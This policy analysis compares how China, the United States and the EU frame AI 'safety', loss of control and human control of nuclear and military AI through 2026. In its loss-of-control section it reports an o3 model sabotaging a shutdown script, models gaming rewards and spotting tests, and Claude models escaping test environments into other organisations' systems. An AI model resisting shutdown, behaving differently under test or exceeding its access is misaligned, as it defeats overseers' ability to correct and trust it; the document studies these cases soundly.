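The breadth of *anquan* suits a doctrine that Xi introduced in 2014, the "holistic view of national security" (*zongti guojia anquan guan*, 总体国家安全观). It extends national security from military defence to almost everything a government does, as the research group Beyond the Horizon explains. Under this doctrine, a shortage of chips, an online rumour and an AI system that escapes its operators can all be national security problems.

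The doctrine also ranks the kinds of security. A white paper of May 2025 makes the people's security the ultimate goal and political security "the fundamental task", in the official English reported by China Daily (2025). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, translated the same phrase as "root". This is closer to the Chinese because it implies that the other kinds of security depend on political security, whereas "task" suggests work assigned to a ministry.

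People arguing about catastrophic risk in Beijing don't have to prove that AI belongs on the security agenda, because the doctrine covers nearly everything. But a proposal that protects the public and weakens the Party's control of information would fail under the doctrine's ranking of priorities, however many lives it might save.

### Content came first

Chinese regulators first applied *anquan* to generative AI by regulating what chatbots say. Their 2023 measures require companies that offer generative AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also go through an *anquan* assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The measures do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, even if those systems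 are dangerous.

In 2024, TC260 issued a standard explaining how companies should comply. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, noted that others, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar internationally. A later version, in force since November 2025, requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month.

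Americans who looked up "AI safety" in Chinese rules therefore found mostly censorship requirements, with some consumer protection. Alex Colville made the fullest case for reading the rules this way in a 2025 article for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave only a stock statement praising the government's work. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also praised official policy.

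Colville also looked at the safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024, whose English version uses "AI safety and security" for *anquan*. Because ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the content standard, he inferred that *anquan* in the pledge probably meant political security first. This inference is weaker than the rest of his case, because a company can help write censorship rules and also test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons. Colville was right about the rules a chatbot had to satisfy before its public launch in China, but those rules do not show what every Chinese official or engineer means by *anquan*.

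Usage has also changed since 2023. In an interview with the China Media Project, an analyst said the 2024 decision was the first at such a high level to use "AI safety" to refer to public safety rather than content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a new standards roadmap showed growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. A Chinese researcher quoted by China Daily said that AI safety governance now extended past "harmful content" to humanity's long-term survival. In a single sentence, he named national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind as its aims. Chinese officials have added the newer dangers to the term's meaning without removing censorship, and the doctrine gives them no reason to separate the two.

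### London and Washington drop "safety"

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud, but would not deal with "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025). The same day, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which warned that the focus was narrowing dangerously.

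Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Zhao would call the first kind of risk a safety problem, since it needs no attacker. Britain had kept it on the agenda but put it under "security", which brought the English word slightly closer in meaning to *anquan*.

The American change went further. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a new name that kept the word "safety". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under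 the guise of national security". The centre's listed tasks still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but they do not include loss of control. The centre would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in "adversary AI systems" and work for American dominance of international standards.

Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The task list supports his view on competition but less so on risk, because testing for weapons-related capabilities continued. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists nearly the same tasks for it, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

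### Closer words, more national meanings

By 2025, officials in all three capitals were discussing dangerous AI as a security issue. This brought them closer in one respect, because biological weapons and cyberattacks are security problems in both languages, and a Chinese official no longer has to ask whether an American "safety" proposal is about racial bias. It also put the subject in terms that suit a bargain between governments. ABC News (2026) reported that the American proposal behind the incident channel was for warnings of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

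But security work protects a particular country, and China and the United States are rivals. As part of its tasks, CAISI treats Chinese models as possible carriers of backdoors. CSET noted that the Chinese standard requires a supply chain security assessment of the hardware a model runs on, and much of the best hardware has been American. Each government's security work thus treats the other country's products as a source of danger. A "safety" institute could more easily have presented its tests as a service to everyone.

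In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words occur near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict, using official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that goodwill alone will not align their rules.

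The EU result rests on many passages, but the American one seems to rest on a single use of "robustness" in the whole collection. The program moved a 15-word window through each text, so a word that occurs once falls within about 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. "Stability" probably occurs nine times in the Chinese texts, nearly always close to *anquan*, but "evaluation" and "rights" score almost as high. The Chinese figures therefore fit the doctrine but do little to show that *anquan* means social order and little else. Even governments that regulate chatbots differently may both want to keep a virus design off the internet.

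### Attempts to fix the terms

Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保), which already refers to guards and protective arrangements, for security and keeping *anquan* for safety. A phrase such as "security-informed safety" now translates into Chinese as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao concedes that laws, standards and textbooks have fixed the old usage, and proposes only that engineers and scholars use *anbao* alongside the official names. The change could help in a safety review of a car, but it would do little for diplomats, because the Party is not going to change the term for national security.

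By April 2024, specialists in the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had decided that they needed a glossary to understand exactly what the other side meant by its terms, according to Brookings. Each team wrote its own, although China Daily reported that Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who led the American team, called it a shared glossary. The American glossary, published by Brookings (2024), takes many of its definitions from Pentagon documents and includes a note that none of its definitions is official.

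The glossary's first version came out in August 2024 and mostly covered weapons, autonomy and command, with terms for risk added later. The teams met in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, while Kyle was there announcing the British name change. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 risk terms and that each team then defined nine. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

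Some of the American definitions are precise enough to test against examples. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's people, or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A fifth of China's population is about 280 million people, so a pandemic that killed 50 million there would not meet the first criterion, though almost anyone would call it a catastrophe. "Trustworthy AI" proved harder, and according to the American entry, defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress". The American glossary has no entry for either "safety" or "security".

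Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently". The work has been useful for that purpose, since a negotiator can now look up what the other side's experts mean by a term. It did not give the two governments a common definition, and neither has adopted the entries.

On the five-level scale, this framing reaches shared words for only part of what *anquan* covers: weapons, cyberattacks and, increasingly, loss of control. The Bletchley declaration put "safety" into a joint text, but Sheehan points out that it placed no new requirements on its signatories. China and the United States both have testing before release, but the Chinese filing rules are largely about speech, while the American tests are mainly about weapons and hacking. The matching clauses of September 2026 do not contain "safety" or "security" in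 English, or *anquan* in Chinese.

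## Loss of control: how the central alignment argument reads in each system

Officials already know what a cyberattack or an epidemic looks like. Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system with no way of getting it back, so governments have to judge that danger largely by an argument. It has four steps:

1. AI systems may come to match or exceed people at most tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
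3. A capable system with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. States should therefore act before such a system exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, makes the strongest version of the argument. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and outlines an international agreement to prohibit building it. A government can have reason to act even if it thinks catastrophe is merely possible. Official texts almost never give a probability, so two governments can sign the same warning when one thinks the risk is one in three and the other thinks it is one in a million.

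### The argument and its critics

AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Critics of the argument's first step expect slower progress in work that a computer can't check, such as running a ministry. But a system that surpassed people only at hacking, persuasion and AI research could still be very hard to contain. Even Trump, who rejects the argument's conclusion, says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

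The claim about training rests on how developers build modern AI models. They adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and a model can score well for the wrong reason. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program steered the boat in circles, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. The boat crashed and caught fire, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Amodei co-wrote the account of the result.

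Critics reply that the researchers chose a bad reward. They add that today's language models have learned from human writing what people usually mean, and that companies lose customers if their products misbehave. Both of these further points are fair, but they rely on developers noticing the faults that remain. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

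The third step is the most disputed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a robot ordered to fetch coffee. Even if the robot doesn't fear death, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Russell answers that nobody has to build it in, since avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task.

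A 2025 experiment by the American group Palisade Research gave Russell's argument some support. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script, although the researchers had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Sceptics suggested that training had merely taught o3 to put finishing its task first, which is the behaviour Russell's example describes. The experiment was artificial, and o3 had no means of surviving outside it.

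Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four incidents in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. None of these meets Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, because Mascellino reports no case in which staff were unable to stop a model. The incidents do show that a developer can be wrong about what its system can reach.

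Critics of early action argue that nobody can write sensible rules for a machine that doesn't exist yet, and that a country that holds back may lose benefits and its lead. Supporters answer that governments usually learn from disasters, tightening the rules after a bad drug or a reactor fire, but might not get that chance with an AI system that nobody can correct. This is a good reason for precautions that sacrifice little, such as tests and off switches. It is less persuasive for a ban, which would bring large and certain losses while the size of the danger is still in dispute.

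### What governments signed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 was the first text on the subject that both China and the United States signed. It refers to risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The European Union and 28 countries signed it, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening of the summit.

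The declaration covers most of the argument, in cautious terms. It calls the capabilities of frontier models poorly understood and hard to predict, which supports the claim about training. It compares future models with present ones, not with people. Its phrase "issues of control" could refer to either a system that nobody can switch off or a chatbot that ignores its instructions. On early action, the signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which might differ by country.

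China and the United States soon stopped signing the same summit texts. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with companies on testing models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a more explicit statement, which mentioned systems that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. The United States signed it. China sent a delegation but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

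The declaration's language on control had more effect in Brussels. The preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats the phrase about control and alignment almost word for word and adds the risk of models that copy themselves. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code on how to comply, which lists loss of control among four dangers that signatories must always examine. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell such models in Europe, so they can face a legal duty there that neither of their own governments has imposed in the same form.

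### "Controllable" in Chinese policy, 2017 to 2025

The Chinese government used the word "controllable" years before it described AI as something that might escape human control. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development. It listed lost jobs, invasions of privacy and damage to social ethics among the possible harms, but not a system that resists its operators. This fits Sheehan's reading that the phrase concerns national security.

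In September 2021, the expert committee under Xue Lan published more specific ethical norms, under which people should be able to halt an AI system at any time and AI should always be under human control. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, the government included the requirement for constant human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of what China wants from international rules.

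According to Sheehan's 2024 account, a small number of eminent scientists in China began to warn publicly about extreme AI risks after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and their warnings moved from the margins of Chinese debate towards its centre. One of these scientists was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Party's July 2024 decision to set up AI safety oversight suggested that the leadership took the warnings seriously. *The Economist* reported that August that a study guide instructed officials to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. Sheehan thought the concern was real but still tied to the wish to catch up with the United States.

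Xi returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders. He said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and repeated the formula from 2017. He also asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which make sense only if something might go wrong after an AI system is in use. But much of the session was about self-reliance in chips and software, so an American reader could fairly take "controllable" there to mean free of foreign suppliers.

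### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the standards committee TC260, describes the danger more fully. Its list of ethical risks starts with discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, and ends with AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries "to seize control from humans". Elsewhere, "loss of control" means an ordinary breakdown in, for example, a self-driving car or a financial system, so counting uses of the term would exaggerate the drafters' concern about the extreme case.

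Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters also added a reason for urgency, which was that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

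Sheehan and Singer found several practical additions in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, including a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with measures such as restoring an earlier version of a model if a new one goes wrong.

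These measures would work well against an ordinary fault, but a circuit breaker is less useful against the system the drafters describe. A program able to compete with people for control might also disable the switch, as o3 did in some of Palisade's runs. The framework is also guidance, with no legal force of its own. Sheehan and Singer note that it covers nearly thirty risks and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. But they think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. That makes the passages on loss of control better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreigners would be.

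TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's talks at the White House. The Chinese preface states that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The 2024 version had placed this danger in the future, while the new one describes a trend that it says has begun. It also adds an appendix on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

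The same text makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing risks its starting point and goal, so an official could quote it to support either caution or speed. Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed that the new version is not compulsory but said regulators could use it as a yardstick when they inspect companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The internet regulator guided the drafting, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) notes, so companies have reason to take that possibility seriously.

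When Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, he was repeating an established position. The English text of the 2023 initiative contains nearly the same clause. The advance was that Xi said it to Trump himself, whereas it had earlier appeared in a Foreign Ministry document. Official English versions of Xi's remarks also differed. Xinhua published one that referred to AI's "safety risks" and another, on the same day, that referred to its "security risks".

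### The American line from Biden to Trump

Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 came two days before the Bletchley Declaration and was more explicit about loss of control. It had legal force and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. One of the dangers that could bring a model within its scope was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is the third step of the argument. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and three days later signed another that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy.

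The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. It doesn't mention machines taking control from people, but it accepts much of the alignment argument's claim about training. The plan says engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and it proposes a military research programme on interpretability and control. It presents the problem as an obstacle to using AI in defence. Military officials who won't deploy unpredictable systems may therefore want much the same research as scientists who fear such systems will escape human control.

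Later documents kept this emphasis. In *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles*, Kim lists the main subjects for legislation as child protection, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation and the workforce, and does not include loss of control. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet from June, the White House celebrates agreements to put AI from eight companies on the military's classified networks.

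The incidents at AI companies brought the subject back. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control:

- Companies monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
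- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The wording of the first layer comes from the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump signed a text that treats alignment as something companies need to check. But the text doesn't explain why a model might be misaligned, and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An executive could keep the promise while believing that AI will never resist correction.

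The accord is voluntary. Mascellino notes that it creates no regulatory requirements, and Basu found only a vague reference to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies' audits will be better evidence than the signing ceremony if outsiders can read them.

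Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on the Washington summit. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected to exchange methods with China for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

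The two men's statements are compatible, because Trump rejected a forecast and Bessent described how people should run the technology, which someone can support without believing that AI will ever try to escape. For a Chinese negotiator, though, it matters that Trump can overrule his treasury secretary. Bessent can probably discuss testing methods under the existing mandate, but he would need Trump's approval for any joint text that called loss of control a threat to humanity.

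### Which steps each government accepts

| Step | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may match or exceed people | Accepted as a possibility in the 2025 framework, with early signs noted in 2026 | Accepted by Trump as a promise, not a danger | The AI Act compares models with other models, not with people |
| Training may not produce the intended goals | Partly accepted: unpredictable outputs (2024), value alignment (2025) | Partly accepted: the 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 accord | Accepted in the AI Act's preamble |
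| A system could escape correction | Accepted as a future possibility since 2024 | In the 2023 order, revoked in 2025; Trump dismisses the larger threat | Accepted in the preamble and in the 2025 code |
| States should act first | Accepted in guidance, with innovation as the first priority | New rules resisted; voluntary company controls accepted | Accepted in binding law |

The American framework for Congress omits loss of control. This is weaker evidence of disbelief than an explicit rejection would be, because the drafters may have thought the subject belonged in a different document. But the president's own remarks make disbelief the better explanation.

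Chinese drafters openly describe the fear of losing control of AI, but the measures they attach to it are mostly optional. American officials now avoid describing that fear, yet they have obtained promises of monitoring and outside audits from the companies that build many of the strongest models. A Chinese official will therefore probably get more from an American counterpart by asking how the audits work than by asking for an endorsement of the fear. The American could usefully ask in return whether any Chinese company has tested its circuit breaker.

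The word "global" also divides the two governments. Version 2.0 of the framework calls for rules made through the United Nations and other international bodies, according to Geopolitechs. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. The Action Plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. If Beijing uses the case for early action to argue for new world institutions, Washington will see a bid for influence, whatever the merits of the warning about AI.

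### A failure and a principle

A government that signs a sentence about "loss of control" concedes that its own companies might cause such a failure, and other governments can then ask how likely that is and what it has done to prevent it. A government can affirm "human control" as a principle without admitting that anything is wrong, so Trump's officials can support it while he mocks the fear of losing control, and Chinese officials can support it while they put innovation first.

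The principle also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. Sheehan and Singer write that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control, and this may be a large part of Chinese leaders' worry. An American official is more likely to think of a company's engineers or a military commander. Both sides can sign without agreeing on which humans are meant, as Sunstein would expect of an abstract principle. Signing doesn't settle whether a regulator may order a company to stop training a model, or who decides that a system has become unsafe to run.

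The record mostly supports the view that the principle of human control is easier to sign than a statement about losing it. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima for one case, the use of nuclear weapons, six months after China had declined to sign the more explicit language in Seoul. Bletchley is the exception, since both countries signed a text there that raised a failure of control. But that text used the mild phrase "issues of control", and Biden had just put the same concern into an executive order.

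On the five-level scale, loss of control reached a joint text in 2023, but the September 2026 clauses on the dialogue and the incident channel do not repeat it. China and the United States now have something closer to parallel commitments, which are weak because the Chinese framework is optional and the American accord is voluntary. There is also no good evidence of changed behaviour. The accord followed accidents at American companies, and the accounts of it do not suggest that an agreement with China played a part.

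China and the United States share only wording on human control of AI in general, in statements by Xi and Bessent. Officials could make that wording more specific by deciding whether a model breaking out of its test environment, as Anthropic's did, counts as an incident that one government should report to the other.

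## Human control over nuclear and military decisions

China and the United States have agreed most firmly on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024. Two years later, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had extended human control to military decisions in general, though the Chinese readout does not confirm this. The wider version also raises the question of how much a person has to know and do before a decision counts as human, which the nuclear version mostly avoids.

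### Why nuclear powers accept it easily

Nuclear powers had strict rules about who may launch a weapon long before AI became a concern. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and launch crews check codes and act in pairs. In China, the authority lies with the top leadership through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the rule that the Party "commands the gun" goes back to Mao. A computer that could start a nuclear war would break these rules, as would an officer who launched without orders, so an official in either capital can argue for human control by quoting existing doctrine. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system built to retaliate after an attack had cut off the leadership, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

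The parties don't have to accept a particular theory of AI either. One general may think AI is too unreliable for such a decision and another may fear that it will soon outwit people, but both can support the same wording. This fits Sunstein's idea better than a general endorsement of human control would, because the parties agree on a fairly concrete result.

The pledge also requires little change, since neither government was publicly planning to let a machine order a nuclear strike. By the test of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the agreement is therefore shallow. But it does rule out the kind of automated system for nuclear retaliation that a few specialists have wanted. Two American defence academics, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed one in 2019 because new weapons were shortening the time a president would have to respond. If more officials come to share that worry, opponents of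 automation will be able to cite the presidential pledge.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

The Western nuclear powers used similar language first. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi would promise at their meeting in California to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they announced only talks on AI. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge. Unofficial groups of experts had also been discussing the idea.

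On 16 November 2024 the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They had also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout attributed both points to both presidents. The two readouts therefore count as matching text on the five-level scale, and the positions came from the two people with the most authority over the weapons concerned.

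Biden had two months left in office. In December Congress added a related policy to the annual defence act: AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The act doesn't mention China, but it means the American position no longer depends only on a former president's commitment.

### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Western pledge of 2022 also covered the actions that inform it. The Lima sentence therefore doesn't apply to software that classifies radar signals as missiles or birds, ranks a president's options, or predicts what the other side will do next. The American military wants such tools. In October 2024, three weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces,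 said that AI would improve decision-making but that the military must never let it make the decisions. His position is compatible with the Lima sentence.

The sentence also does not provide for verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show which program runs on a computer in a bunker. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has, and an engineer could replace the program the day after the inspection. The pledge therefore depends on each government's wish to keep humans in control of the decision. That is a fairly good guarantee in peacetime, but it would be weaker if leaders feared that a first strike could kill them before they had time to respond.

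### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

In his CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, Bessent described the new understanding in several ways, according to AsiaOne. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

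An air defence battery that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the broadest of these versions but comply with the narrowest, because firing at one rocket is not a major operation. The broadest version is also odd as a rule about control, since it lets the machine make the decision as long as a person is involved. Bessent was talking on television and may not have chosen each word carefully. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted eight days later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work, so his words still could not be checked against an official explanation.

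In Xinhua's English version of the Chinese readout, the two sides "agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship, while Xi's call for human control appears separately as his own view. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi had made much the same appeal in Washington in September, while Trump resisted curbs. Nothing in the Shenzhen sentence shows that Xi had since added a commitment about armed forces.

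Two later texts did not confirm the military point, though both would have been natural places to do so. On the same day as their meeting, Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. None of its four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons, mentions AI. A week later China's defence ministry held its monthly press conference, and Xinhua's summary covers India, Taiwan, Japan and military medicine, but not AI.

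Beijing has therefore not confirmed the military point in its readout, the joint declaration or that summary. None of these texts contradicts Bessent, and Xi may well have agreed with Trump at their meeting, since a leader who wants all AI under human control presumably wants military AI under it too. But an agreement reported by only one side lacks even shared wording, and it is much weaker than what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima.

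### Who could turn it into practice

The US Treasury secretary announced this rule, but military officers would have to apply it. The two militaries have their own channel, a working group on crisis communication and prevention, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to China's defence ministry (国防部, 2026). They discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and misjudgment, though the ministry's short account does not mention AI. In September they had agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible, Xinhua reported. Officers in the working group could discuss what each side would do if an autonomous drone crossed a line by mistake, without waiting for their leaders to define human control.

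The declaration with Putin offers another opportunity because it promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Russia was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a comparable public pledge. Signing the Lima sentence would require as little of Moscow as it did of Beijing. There are reasons to keep expectations low, however. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders set no time frame for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China has also long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

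### American "judgment" and Chinese "control"

American officials usually use different wording for weapons in general than for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive permits such weapons, though many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

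American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgment does not require steering each shot. A captain uses judgment when he fires a missile at a patch of sea, knowing that it will pick out an enemy warship there by itself, but he does not control the missile in the ordinary sense once it has left the ship. The United States has therefore been wary of "human control" as a legal standard for weapons, although it accepted the phrase in Lima.

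Chinese diplomats use "human control" freely, and limit its effect by defining very narrowly what should be banned. In a paper submitted to the UN talks in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It described the unacceptable kind by five features, which it had first listed in 2018:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any stage of its task.
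- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics object that China's proposed ban would cover almost nothing. A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it recognises is plainly an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But if its operators can recall it, or if it attacks only tanks, it lacks at least one of the five features on the Chinese list and would not be banned. No sensible commander would want a weapon with all five, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2018 China also said that the ban it supported would apply only to the use of such weapons, not their development.

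The Chinese paper introduces its list with "include but not limited to", so the features may be typical signs of an unacceptable weapon and need not all be present. The paper also requires that acceptable weapons stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and can be suspended at any time. That last condition is stricter than anything in the American phrase, because it would exclude the captain's missile if he could not call it back. But the paper doesn't explain what happens to weapons between the two categories, which include most of the weapons that armies want.

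Both governments thus use wording that leaves their own programmes largely unaffected. The American phrase allows a person's role in the decision to be small and to come early. The Chinese list defines forbidden weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Both governments could therefore sign a joint statement on "human control of military AI" without stopping any of their projects.

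### Three cases

The differences are easier to see in particular situations. The table sets Bessent's broadest wording beside the American directive and the Chinese paper.

| Case | "Humans should always be involved" | American directive | Chinese paper of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves targets from an AI-ranked list in seconds | Met | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Acceptable if under human control and within the laws of war |
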